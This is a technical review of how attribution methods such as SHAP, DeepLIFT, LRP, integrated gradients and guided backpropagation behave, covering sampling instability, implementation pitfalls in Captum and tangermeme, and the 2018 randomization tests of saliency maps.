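Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations change between runs, a variation they call explanation multiplicity. They used four data sets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. For each prediction they computed five explanations, each with a different background of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs.

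The table shows the share of pairs that differed for one of the networks, an FT-Transformer, with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn rows. "Give Me Some Credit" is a set of borrowers' records used to predict serious late payment.

| Data set | Rows | Features | Different top three | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
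| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

For 67.7% of the borrowers in the last row, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature.

One applicant in the German Credit data shows how bad this can get. The network gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk. One run put credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in the top three, while another put savings, checking account and credit history there. Over the five runs, the scores ranged widely:

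| Feature | Scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

This applicant is far from typical. The median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while this applicant had none. But someone who received only one of these explanations could not tell which kind of case theirs was.

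Explanations were generally more stable when the predicted probability was above 0.9 or below 0.1 than when it was near 0.5. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, several types of model showed the reverse, possibly because the SHAP scores there are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the seed used to train the model while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small data sets, but redrawing changed them more on the two large ones. A different explanation may be justified after retraining, because the retrained model is a different function, whereas redrawing the background leaves the model unchanged.

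### How much disagreement is a lot

Whether these explanations look stable depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues used three: the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores, the Jaccard distance between the sets of top three features, and rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. The Jaccard distance is the number of features that appear in only one set divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 0.5 if one of the three features changes and 1 if all three do.

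They compared each measure with a random reference. For the Euclidean distance, the reference model randomly divides a total score of 0.4 among the features, with a fixed third of them receiving most of it on average. For the rankings, the reference model starts from a common order and shuffles it slightly, so that orders with more reversed pairs are less likely. They ran each model with a range of settings and took the smallest distance as the threshold.

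The Euclidean distance exceeded its threshold in about 0% of pairs, while the top-three distance often exceeded its own. The paper calls this an illusion of stability, but the Euclidean threshold is harder to exceed. For ten features, the paper's formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. Suppose four features score (0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07) in one run and (0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10) in another, and the other six score zero. The ranking of the four is reversed, yet the distance is only 0.045. The top-three threshold is below 0.5, so replacing one feature is enough to exceed it. Much of the contrast between 0% and 49% therefore comes from the choice of thresholds. The top feature changed in 42.9% of pairs, which is stronger evidence of instability because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

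### Separating the two sources

Kernel SHAP could evaluate up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition in the three data sets with ten features or fewer, so the disagreement between its runs on those data sets must come from the background sample. When the researchers used all the Diabetes training rows as the background, the disagreement fell to about 0%.

German Credit has 65,536 possible feature coalitions, so the runs left most of them out. With all 790 training rows as the background, every run used the same rows. For the two kinds of neural network, 9–13% of pairs still had different top three features because the runs sampled different coalitions.

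Runs disagreed even more on a set of heart recordings with 278 features, where 1,024 coalitions are a tiny fraction of the total. The top three features differed in 78–84% of pairs of runs. Since version 0.47, KernelExplainer keeps only ten features by default and assigns zero to the rest. In this experiment, about a third of the features kept by either of two runs were kept by both.

### K-means backgrounds

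For large data sets, the SHAP documentation suggests summarising the background with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. The centres barely change between runs, so the scores barely change either. But replacing the rows with cluster centres changes the background, and the model's average output over the centres can differ from its average output over the rows.

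Suppose f = x₁² + 8x₂ and the data consist of three rows, (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 6). A single cluster has its centre at (3, 3). For the input (6, 6):

| Background | Average of x₁² | Average of 8x₂ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rows | 15 | 24 | (21, 24) |
| Cluster centre | 9 | 24 | (27, 24) |

The centre preserves the average of x₂ but not of x₁², so it reverses the ranking every time. For a linear model, centres weighted by cluster size would preserve all the averages and do better than a random sample.

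Hwang and colleagues compared the scores from each kind of background with those from the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 6% with random rows, and 16% with 100 rows chosen to match the data's overall distribution. The results for neural networks are harder to interpret because the sampled and full-data runs did not always explain the same output. K-means gave the most consistent results across repeated runs, but for this tree they were the furthest from the full-data result, which rerunning K-means alone would not reveal.

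In these experiments, Kernel SHAP weighted each centre by its cluster's size, while Permutation SHAP weighted all centres equally, so a cluster of five rows had as much influence as one of 5,000. *EMS Coreset* (2026) proposes a weighted summary instead and tests it with 64 points. On census data, its scores were closer on average to the full-data scores than those from K-means, though K-means had a slightly smaller worst error.

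### Larger samples and exact computation

One way to reduce the variation in SHAP scores is to use more background rows. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background samples at each size, with sizes ranging from 100 to 1,000 rows. In theory, using ten times as many rows should reduce the variance of the scores tenfold. The measured reduction ranged from about fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium.

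They also ranked the features by their total absolute scores over 13,476 patients. Although each total summed thousands of predictions, the rankings still changed between backgrounds, as expected when all the predictions share the same sampling error. The top and bottom of the ranking changed less than the middle. This was one network and one data set, but Hwang and colleagues found a similar improvement on Give Me Some Credit, where the FT-Transformer's top three changed in 49% of pairs with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600.

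Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to compute one set of 9,000 explanations on that data, with 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions. Using all 36,000 training rows would take about 360 days.

For tree models, exact computation is now often fast enough that sampling is unnecessary. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) computed exact marginal scores for 3 million rows, with 5 million background rows and 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The method's preparation time grows as 3^D for trees of depth D. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to 2^D, so the factor at a depth of 21 is about 2 million instead of 10 billion. No comparably fast exact method is known for neural networks in general, so users of networks with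 many features still have to sample.

Even exact scores are exact only for a given background. A training set is a sample, so using it to compare an applicant with the wider population introduces the same kind of error. In the linear example, a training set of 790 rows would put the two features in the wrong order 16% of the time, and rerunning the program on the same rows would not reveal the error.

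The user also has to choose which population to compare with. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ scores loan applicants, who average 0 on both features, and those the bank accepted average 0.2 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. For the applicant at (0.50, 0.45), the exact SHAP values are (0.50, 0.45) against all applicants and (0.30, 0.45) against the accepted ones. The top feature changes from x₁ to x₂ without any sampling error, so a larger background sample can't settle which comparison the applicant should get.

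## DeepLIFT/SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation: rules hidden in the code

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both pass a score backwards through a neural network. Each name covers several rules for dividing that score, and the choice between them is often made in library code that few users read.

### Ratios instead of slopes

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, presented DeepLIFT as a remedy for gradients that are zero or that jump. The program runs the network on the input and on a baseline, which they call a reference, and records the value of every unit both times. For an operation y = f(x) with one input, such as a ReLU, it replaces the slope with a ratio of differences, called a multiplier:

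m = Δy / Δx = (f(x) − f(x′)) / (x − x′)

Linear operations keep their ordinary weights. When the change in a nonlinear operation's input from its baseline value, Δx, is almost zero, the program uses the ordinary slope as the multiplier. It combines weights and multipliers by the chain rule, as it would for a gradient, then multiplies each feature's total by that feature's difference from its baseline value.

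For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12 with a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input rises from −10 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT's multiplier is therefore 2/12, and x scores 12 · 2/12 = 2, the full change in output. Gradient times input gives x a score of 12. That score jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes 10, while the DeepLIFT score rises continuously from 0.

In a network with a single layer of ReLUs, the ratio is each unit's average slope on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT with this rule as integrated gradients applied layer by layer. In deeper networks the two methods can differ. For network g in the first section, DeepLIFT gave (2, −1) and integrated gradients gave (1.5, −0.5).

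### Rescale and RevealCancel

The ratio above is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. The same paper also defines the RevealCancel rule, which treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. It averages the effect of the positive contributions with and without the negative ones, and does the same for the negative contributions.

Rescale and RevealCancel give different scores for min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, the ReLU receives +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂. Its input falls from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0, so the Rescale multiplier is 0 and the scores are (1, 0), as with integrated gradients. Under RevealCancel, the +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it is added before the −3 and by 0 if it is added after, an average of ½. The −3 has an average effect of −½. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so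 the scores are (½, ½), the same as the Baseline Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on trained networks. For handwritten digits, they erased the pixels that most favoured one digit over another and measured how much the network's output changed. RevealCancel did best, and using Rescale on some layers made the results worse. They also simulated DNA sequences containing motifs, short patterns that proteins bind to. When the network had to detect two motifs together, Rescale occasionally assigned no importance to one of them. RevealCancel corrected this, but it was less noisy when they used it only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers.

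According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* class supports only the Rescale rule. A "DeepLIFT" map from Captum therefore doesn't come from the version that did best in either experiment.

DeepLIFT's scores also depend on the choice of output. If f is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1 at both (50, 0) and (100, 100). The scores are (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), so x₁ scores lower at the second point even though it contributes more to the logit there. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining logits, and the original DeepLIFT code on GitHub does so by default. For classifiers with several classes, they suggest subtracting a feature's average contribution over all the classes. This also fixes the weakness of logit gradients described earlier, because it cancels any function added to every logit. Captum's DeepLIFT, like its Saliency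 class, explains whatever output the model returns.

### DeepSHAP, DeepLiftShap and GradientShap

A DeepLIFT score depends on the baseline, so many people average over several:

φᵢ = average over baselines z of (xᵢ − zᵢ) · mᵢ(x, z)

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) links DeepLIFT to SHAP by interpreting DeepLIFT scores as Shapley values for a linearised version of the network. According to *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a Python library for models of DNA, researchers developed DeepSHAP at the same time as DeepLIFT, and people say "DeepLIFT/SHAP" to acknowledge both.

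| Name | Calculation |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP or Deep SHAP | DeepLIFT-style multipliers, averaged over baselines |
| DeepLiftShap (Captum) | The Rescale rule, averaged over at least two baselines |
| GradientShap (Captum) | Ordinary gradients at random points between a noisy copy of the input and random baselines |

GradientShap is the expected-gradients method from the section on baselines, with noise added to the input. It doesn't use DeepLIFT's rules, yet Captum cites *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) for both GradientShap and DeepLiftShap.

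Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page runs these methods on a toy network with one layer of ReLUs. For one of its inputs, the scores are:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | −0.222 | −5.199 |
| DeepLift | 0.000 | −0.222 | −5.199 |
| DeepLiftShap | −0.005 | −0.223 | −5.193 |
| GradientShap | −0.392 | −0.284 | −4.685 |

The first two methods use a baseline of zero and the others use ten baselines very close to zero, so the baselines explain little of the difference. GradientShap used only four noisy samples, which is why it gives feature 1 more weight than feature 2, while the other methods give feature 1 almost none.

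### A layer missing from a list

A program that applies the Rescale rule has to identify which operations are non-linear. Captum and tangermeme each have a list of non-linear layer types and the rules for them. They treat any layer type that isn't on the list as linear and use its ordinary gradient.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows what can go wrong. It compares the two libraries on BPNet, a network trained to predict where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The network reads 2,114 letters of DNA and has two outputs, a total count of binding signals and a profile of how they spread over 1,000 positions. The test sequence was random, with a strong GATA2 motif, AGATAAG, in the middle. The baselines were 20 shuffled copies of the sequence that kept its pairs of neighbouring letters.

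The libraries returned the same scores on the count output. For each baseline, the documentation also gives the convergence delta, which is the sum of the attributions minus the difference in output. Completeness requires this delta to be zero, and the values were about 0.0000001, which is rounding error.

The profile output has 1,000 logits, but an attribution explains one number. The documented approach is therefore to multiply each logit by its softmax probability and add up the products. A custom layer does this multiplication, and neither library's list included it. Across the 20 baselines, the sums of the scores were off from the difference in output by 0.66 to 1.40. tangermeme printed a warning, but Captum returned the same incorrect scores without one. After the user added the layer to tangermeme's list, the gaps fell below 0.000001. Editing Captum's internal list also brought its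 gaps close to zero.

Ancona and colleagues had already pointed out that DeepLIFT, as they formulate it, loses completeness when a network multiplies features. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, both factors are 2 and the output is 4. Using the ordinary gradient of the product assigns the full 4 to each factor, so the scores (4, 4) sum to 8. Splitting the product equally gives (2, 2), which sums to 4, as completeness requires.

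For the strong motif, the incorrect plot highlighted the same letters as the corrected one but made them too large. The error mattered more for a weaker motif, GATAA, where the gaps were 0.61 to 1.06. This motif stood out in the incorrect plot and disappeared after the correction. The network's predicted profile for that sequence had almost no visible peak, so a biologist who saw only the incorrect plot could have overestimated the predicted binding.

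Tangermeme's developer wrote this comparison and presents the automatic warning as one of the tool's advantages. Still, the page shows its code and the gaps, and tangermeme's scores were just as wrong until the user registered the layer. Tangermeme's implementation is based on Captum's. The comparison covers one network and artificial sequences. The developer thinks that missing warnings have "almost certainly" led users to calculate attributions incorrectly, but doesn't count the cases.

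### When the convergence delta misleads

A convergence delta can also be large when the scores are correct. A DNA model represents each position by four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Changing a letter changes two of these numbers together, so genomics researchers usually apply a correction to the multipliers through a custom function. Captum calculates its delta after any such function runs. On the count output, where its scores were correct, its deltas were between −2.27 and −3.78. Captum does document that the delta is reliable only without a custom function.

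Graphics processors add rounding error. For the count output, the gaps were about 0.0000001 on an ordinary processor and as much as 0.0001 on a graphics processor, and switching to 64-bit numbers almost eliminated them on both. tangermeme's documentation suggests that gaps regularly above 0.01 point to a missing rule. It also advises comparing the gap with the prediction, because a gap of 0.00001 matters if the prediction is equally small.

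Rescale and RevealCancel both satisfy completeness, so a delta of zero doesn't show which rule a program used.

### What has changed in Captum

After that comparison, Captum added DeepLIFT rules for many operations that programmers write directly instead of as layers, including exponentials, products, division, softmax and matrix multiplication. These rules were in the source code on Captum's website by June 2026. The new rule for products splits the credit as in the (2, 2) example. According to a comment in the code, the shap library's DeepExplainer uses the same split. Captum's new rule should remove the fault in the GATA2 example, because the unregistered layer contained a product.

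The list of layers is still there, however, and operations without a rule get the ordinary gradient. Layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, has no rule. The code has a rule for squares but not for cubes, so the scores can depend on how a programmer writes the same function. For x³ at x = 2, with a baseline of zero, the output rises by 8. The product rule gives the function a score of 8 if it is written as x · x · x, but the ordinary gradient gives it 12 · 2 = 24 if it is written as a power. Captum still calculates the convergence delta only if the user asks for it.

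Updates can introduce errors too. According to a GitHub bug report, between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 Captum changed the format of the gradients it passes to its DeepLIFT rules. The rule for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, still expected the old format, so it used only the first part of the gradient. The 2026 code uses the whole gradient.

### One layer under four LRP rules

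LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output itself instead of a difference from a baseline. Each unit passes its score, called relevance, back to the units that feed it. In the epsilon rule, zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times its weight into unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the total input to unit j. A tiny ε only prevents division by zero. *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains that ε also absorbs some relevance where contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory, so a larger ε affects the scores.

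The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before it calculates the shares. The rule in the first section that doubled positive contributions was a gamma rule with γ = 1. The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, then weights the two parts by α and −β, where α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions.

A small layer shows the effect. Let f = A + B, where A = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂) and B = ReLU(2x₂). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, A is 1 and B is 2, so these units pass back relevances of 1 and 2.

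| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε close to 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.17 | 1.83 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, A divides its relevance of 1 into 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, and B gives its 2 to x₂. In the last row, A gives all its relevance to x₁ because x₂ contributes negatively to A. The top feature changes from x₁ in the first row to x₂ in the last, although three of the four rules give scores that add up to the output. Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 3 to 4, but the scores from the last two rules don't show this.

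The same issue arises with trained networks. Ancona and colleagues discuss Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method closely related to the last row, which assumes that the input contains no evidence against the prediction. Its maps are sparser and entirely positive. But when they removed the pixels with the most negative scores from a digit image, the network's output rose, so the image did contain such evidence. A map without negative values can reflect the rule instead of the image. (Rules of this kind also behave differently in the randomization tests discussed later.)

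Many users combine LRP rules in a composite, for example epsilon near the output and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. This resembles the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that worked best on simulated DNA. In a caption, "LRP" alone could refer to any rule in the table or to a composite of several.

### Different names, same scores

Methods with different names can also be equivalent. Ancona and colleagues prove that epsilon-LRP with a negligible ε equals gradient times input if all the network's non-linear operations are ReLUs. They also prove that it equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if the network has no biases (constants added to a unit's input) and its non-linear operations output 0 for an input of 0. A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions, so all three methods give the same scores.

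The proof rewrites each method as a gradient calculation with a different factor at every non-linear operation. Gradient times input uses the slope, epsilon-LRP uses f(z)/z, and DeepLIFT uses its ratio of differences. For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope: 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a ReLU network without biases, a baseline of zero sets every unit to zero, so DeepLIFT's ratio also becomes f(z)/z. Integrated gradients from zero give the same result, because shrinking the input towards zero never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path.

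The next table uses a baseline of zero throughout. Only the first function meets all the conditions.

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Epsilon-LRP | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B at (1, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |
| ReLU(x − 10) at 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh(x) at 2 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| sigmoid(x) at 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

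In the second row, epsilon-LRP gives 12 to x and −10 to the bias. A program that leaves the bias out of the denominator would give x a score of 2 instead, so even this row depends on the implementation. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, which makes f(z)/z very large when z is near 0. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP did not produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, because a few features received most of the score.

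Other papers state these results with different conditions. *Robust Explainability* says, without conditions, that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient times input, but the second row is a counterexample. Sarpong and Commey limit the match between epsilon-LRP and gradient times input to ReLU networks without biases, which is narrower than the theorem requires.

Researchers sometimes run several methods and trust the features on which they agree. On a ReLU network without biases, these four methods always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence. Most real networks have biases, which can make DeepLIFT and gradient times input give different results, but epsilon-LRP and gradient times input are still equivalent if ReLUs are the only non-linear operations.

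## The 2018 randomization tests: attributions that barely depend on the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the model has learned. They found that some methods return nearly the same map after many of the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers, even though every method in the earlier sections takes a trained model as an input.

The parameter randomization test compares attributions from a trained network with those from the same network with random weights. The data randomization test compares attributions from a network trained on true labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, its attributions should change in both tests.

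### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained the small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of greyscale clothing images.

The tests randomized weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, so each step leaves fewer trained layers. In Inception v3 this took 17 steps. Independent randomization replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer alone.

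After each step they compared the new map with the original using four measures: Spearman correlation of the signed values, Spearman correlation of the absolute values, SSIM, and a measure of whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions. To check the scale of these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value can't easily arise by chance.

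In the data randomization test, each small network was trained on shuffled labels until its predictions matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorising, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images. Each network's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

### Results by method

| Method | After randomizing weights | After training on shuffled labels |
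|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Highlighted areas become more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the picture looks similar | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps pixel by pixel. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The map from the trained network was nearly indistinguishable from the map they got after randomizing all its weights.

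It is easy to see why Grad-CAM depends on the upper layers. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of values showing where the filter responds. With Aₖ for the k-th feature map and αₖ for the average slope of the class logit with respect to its values:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

Suppose two feature maps cover two regions, with values (4, 0) and (1, 3) and average slopes of 1 and −1. The weighted sum is (3, −3), and the ReLU turns it into (3, 0), which highlights the first region. If randomizing the layers above changes the slopes to −1 and 1, the map becomes (0, 3), which highlights the second region.

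Even so, Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure. When measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

The result for Guided Grad-CAM is doubtful. The method multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so its map must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, and it should change when that map changes. But in the peer reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, and were nonzero even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps of both guided methods from changing while the early layers were randomized. The claim that guided backpropagation doesn't change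 no matter how much of the network is random is therefore too strong. With working code, however, its map still didn't change when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, which makes the final decision.

SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test, but a recent weight test gave a mixed result. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, ran the cascading test on 40 images from its apple classes. Randomizing the classifier at the top of the network lowered the Spearman correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Randomizing the whole network lowered the correlations to 0.18 and 0.26, respectively.

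### Why integrated gradients gave two answers

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on whether the comparison kept the scores' signs. In Inception v3, the correlation between the original and post-randomization scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation between their absolute values stayed high, and a bird's outline was still visible in the map after several more randomization steps.

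The input multiplier causes this. For example, a handwritten digit might cover 20 of an image's 100 pixels, all equally bright, with the other 80 black. With a baseline of zero, the black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. If we multiply the image by each of two unrelated sets of random slopes and take absolute values, the 20 bright pixels fill the top 20 places in both rankings, and only their order differs. The Spearman correlation between the rankings averages about 0.98 (with tied pixels sharing their average rank). If we keep the signs, each bright pixel is as likely to rank below the black ones as above them, and the correlation averages zero.

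Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied images by random vectors and concluded that the input dominates the product, especially when most of the image is zero. One of the NIPS reviewers thought the underlying problem was that these methods treat zero as special. This makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no pen stroke, but in photographs it causes the problems with black baselines described earlier.

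The signed scores from integrated gradients therefore depend on the trained weights, but a map of their absolute values may mostly show the original photograph.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how a gradient calculation handles each ReLU. An ordinary gradient calculation passes a slope back through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive, and otherwise sets it to zero. An older method called DeconvNet, or deconvolution, passes the slope back only if the slope itself is positive, regardless of the input. Guided backpropagation requires both the input and the slope to be positive.

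| Unit | Slope arriving from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Active | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inactive | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maps look much cleaner than gradient maps, but the second row discards the evidence that a unit counts against the class. This can be a serious loss, as in a small network with two inputs and eight ReLU units, two for each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The output adds one unit of each pair and subtracts the other. The two always cancel, so the output and its gradient are zero for every input.

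At the input (2, 0), the units with the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. Guided backpropagation drops the subtracted unit of each pair and adds the filters of the other two, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). At (0, 2) it gives (0, 2). In both cases the attribution equals the input, even though the model's output doesn't depend on the input. This also violates implementation invariance, because a network with no units computes the same function and would score both features zero.

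Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that something similar happens in random convolutional networks. For a network with one convolutional layer, let y be a patch of the image, w a filter, and V the weight from that filter's unit at that patch to the logit. Apart from scaling, the map is:

Σ over patches, Σ over filters: h(V) · w · [1 if w·y > 0, otherwise 0]

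For the gradient, h(V) is V. Random weights are as often negative as positive, so the terms cancel on average and leave noise. For guided backpropagation, h(V) is V if V is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average is positive and the terms don't cancel. The condition w·y > 0 keeps the filters that point broadly in the same direction as the patch. For every filter on one side of the patch's direction, there is an equally likely one on the other side, so their average points along the patch. Each patch contributes a scaled copy of itself, and the copies add up to the image, whichever class the user asks about. The sum closely matches the image if there are many filters and the patches have similar overall magnitudes.

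This works with a realistic number of filters only if the patches are small. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. On a smaller version of the photograph, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse image than a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet produced noise in the simple convolutional network, but a recognisable image once they added max pooling.

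Training changes the result somewhat. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the trained convolutional filters respond only to certain patterns, and patches without those patterns disappear from the map. The map therefore recovers only part of the image and depends on the lower layers, but it barely depends on the fully connected layers above them. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and left the rest random, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map as in the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

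### Layers that lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues tested several other methods that replace the gradient with custom rules. Like guided backpropagation, all of them except DeepLIFT barely depended on the upper layers. The methods with this problem include the alpha-beta rule of LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions.

The reason differs from the one for guided backpropagation. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit passes 60% of its relevance to one unit in the layer below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevances of (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1).

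| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |
| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) |

Each layer mixes the relevances and shrinks the difference between the classes to a fifth of its previous size. Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every list of relevances into a multiple of the same list, so the upper layers can only rescale the map, and normalising the map for display removes the rescaling.

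Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit instead passes 3 times its relevance to one unit and −2 times to the other, "cat" becomes (3, −2) after one layer and "dog" becomes (−2, 3), so the two are further apart than before. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it failed too when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing.

To measure the effect, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. A composite of LRP rules, with the epsilon rule in the last layers and alpha-beta in the layers below, only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers changed how bright each region of the map was but not the details within it. The problem persists in newer methods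 such as the LRP variant SplitLRP, for which *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because most test photographs contain a single object. A map that highlights the only animal in the picture looks right for any class of animal.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) read these maps more favourably. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* extends the image-recovery theorem to LRP and other methods, and to a wider range of random weights. They argue that the maps show which input information the model uses, and shouldn't be read as scores for the pixels. This fits the finding that trained filters remove some patches. But it gives up the usual meaning of an attribution, since a map of the information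 used for both "cat" and "dog" doesn't show how much each pixel contributed to either.

### Edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked very similar to some saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM).

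To explain how a network can produce edges, they analysed one with a single 3×3 filter w. It applies the filter at every position of the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Let a be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is:

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ a(i+k, j+l) · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

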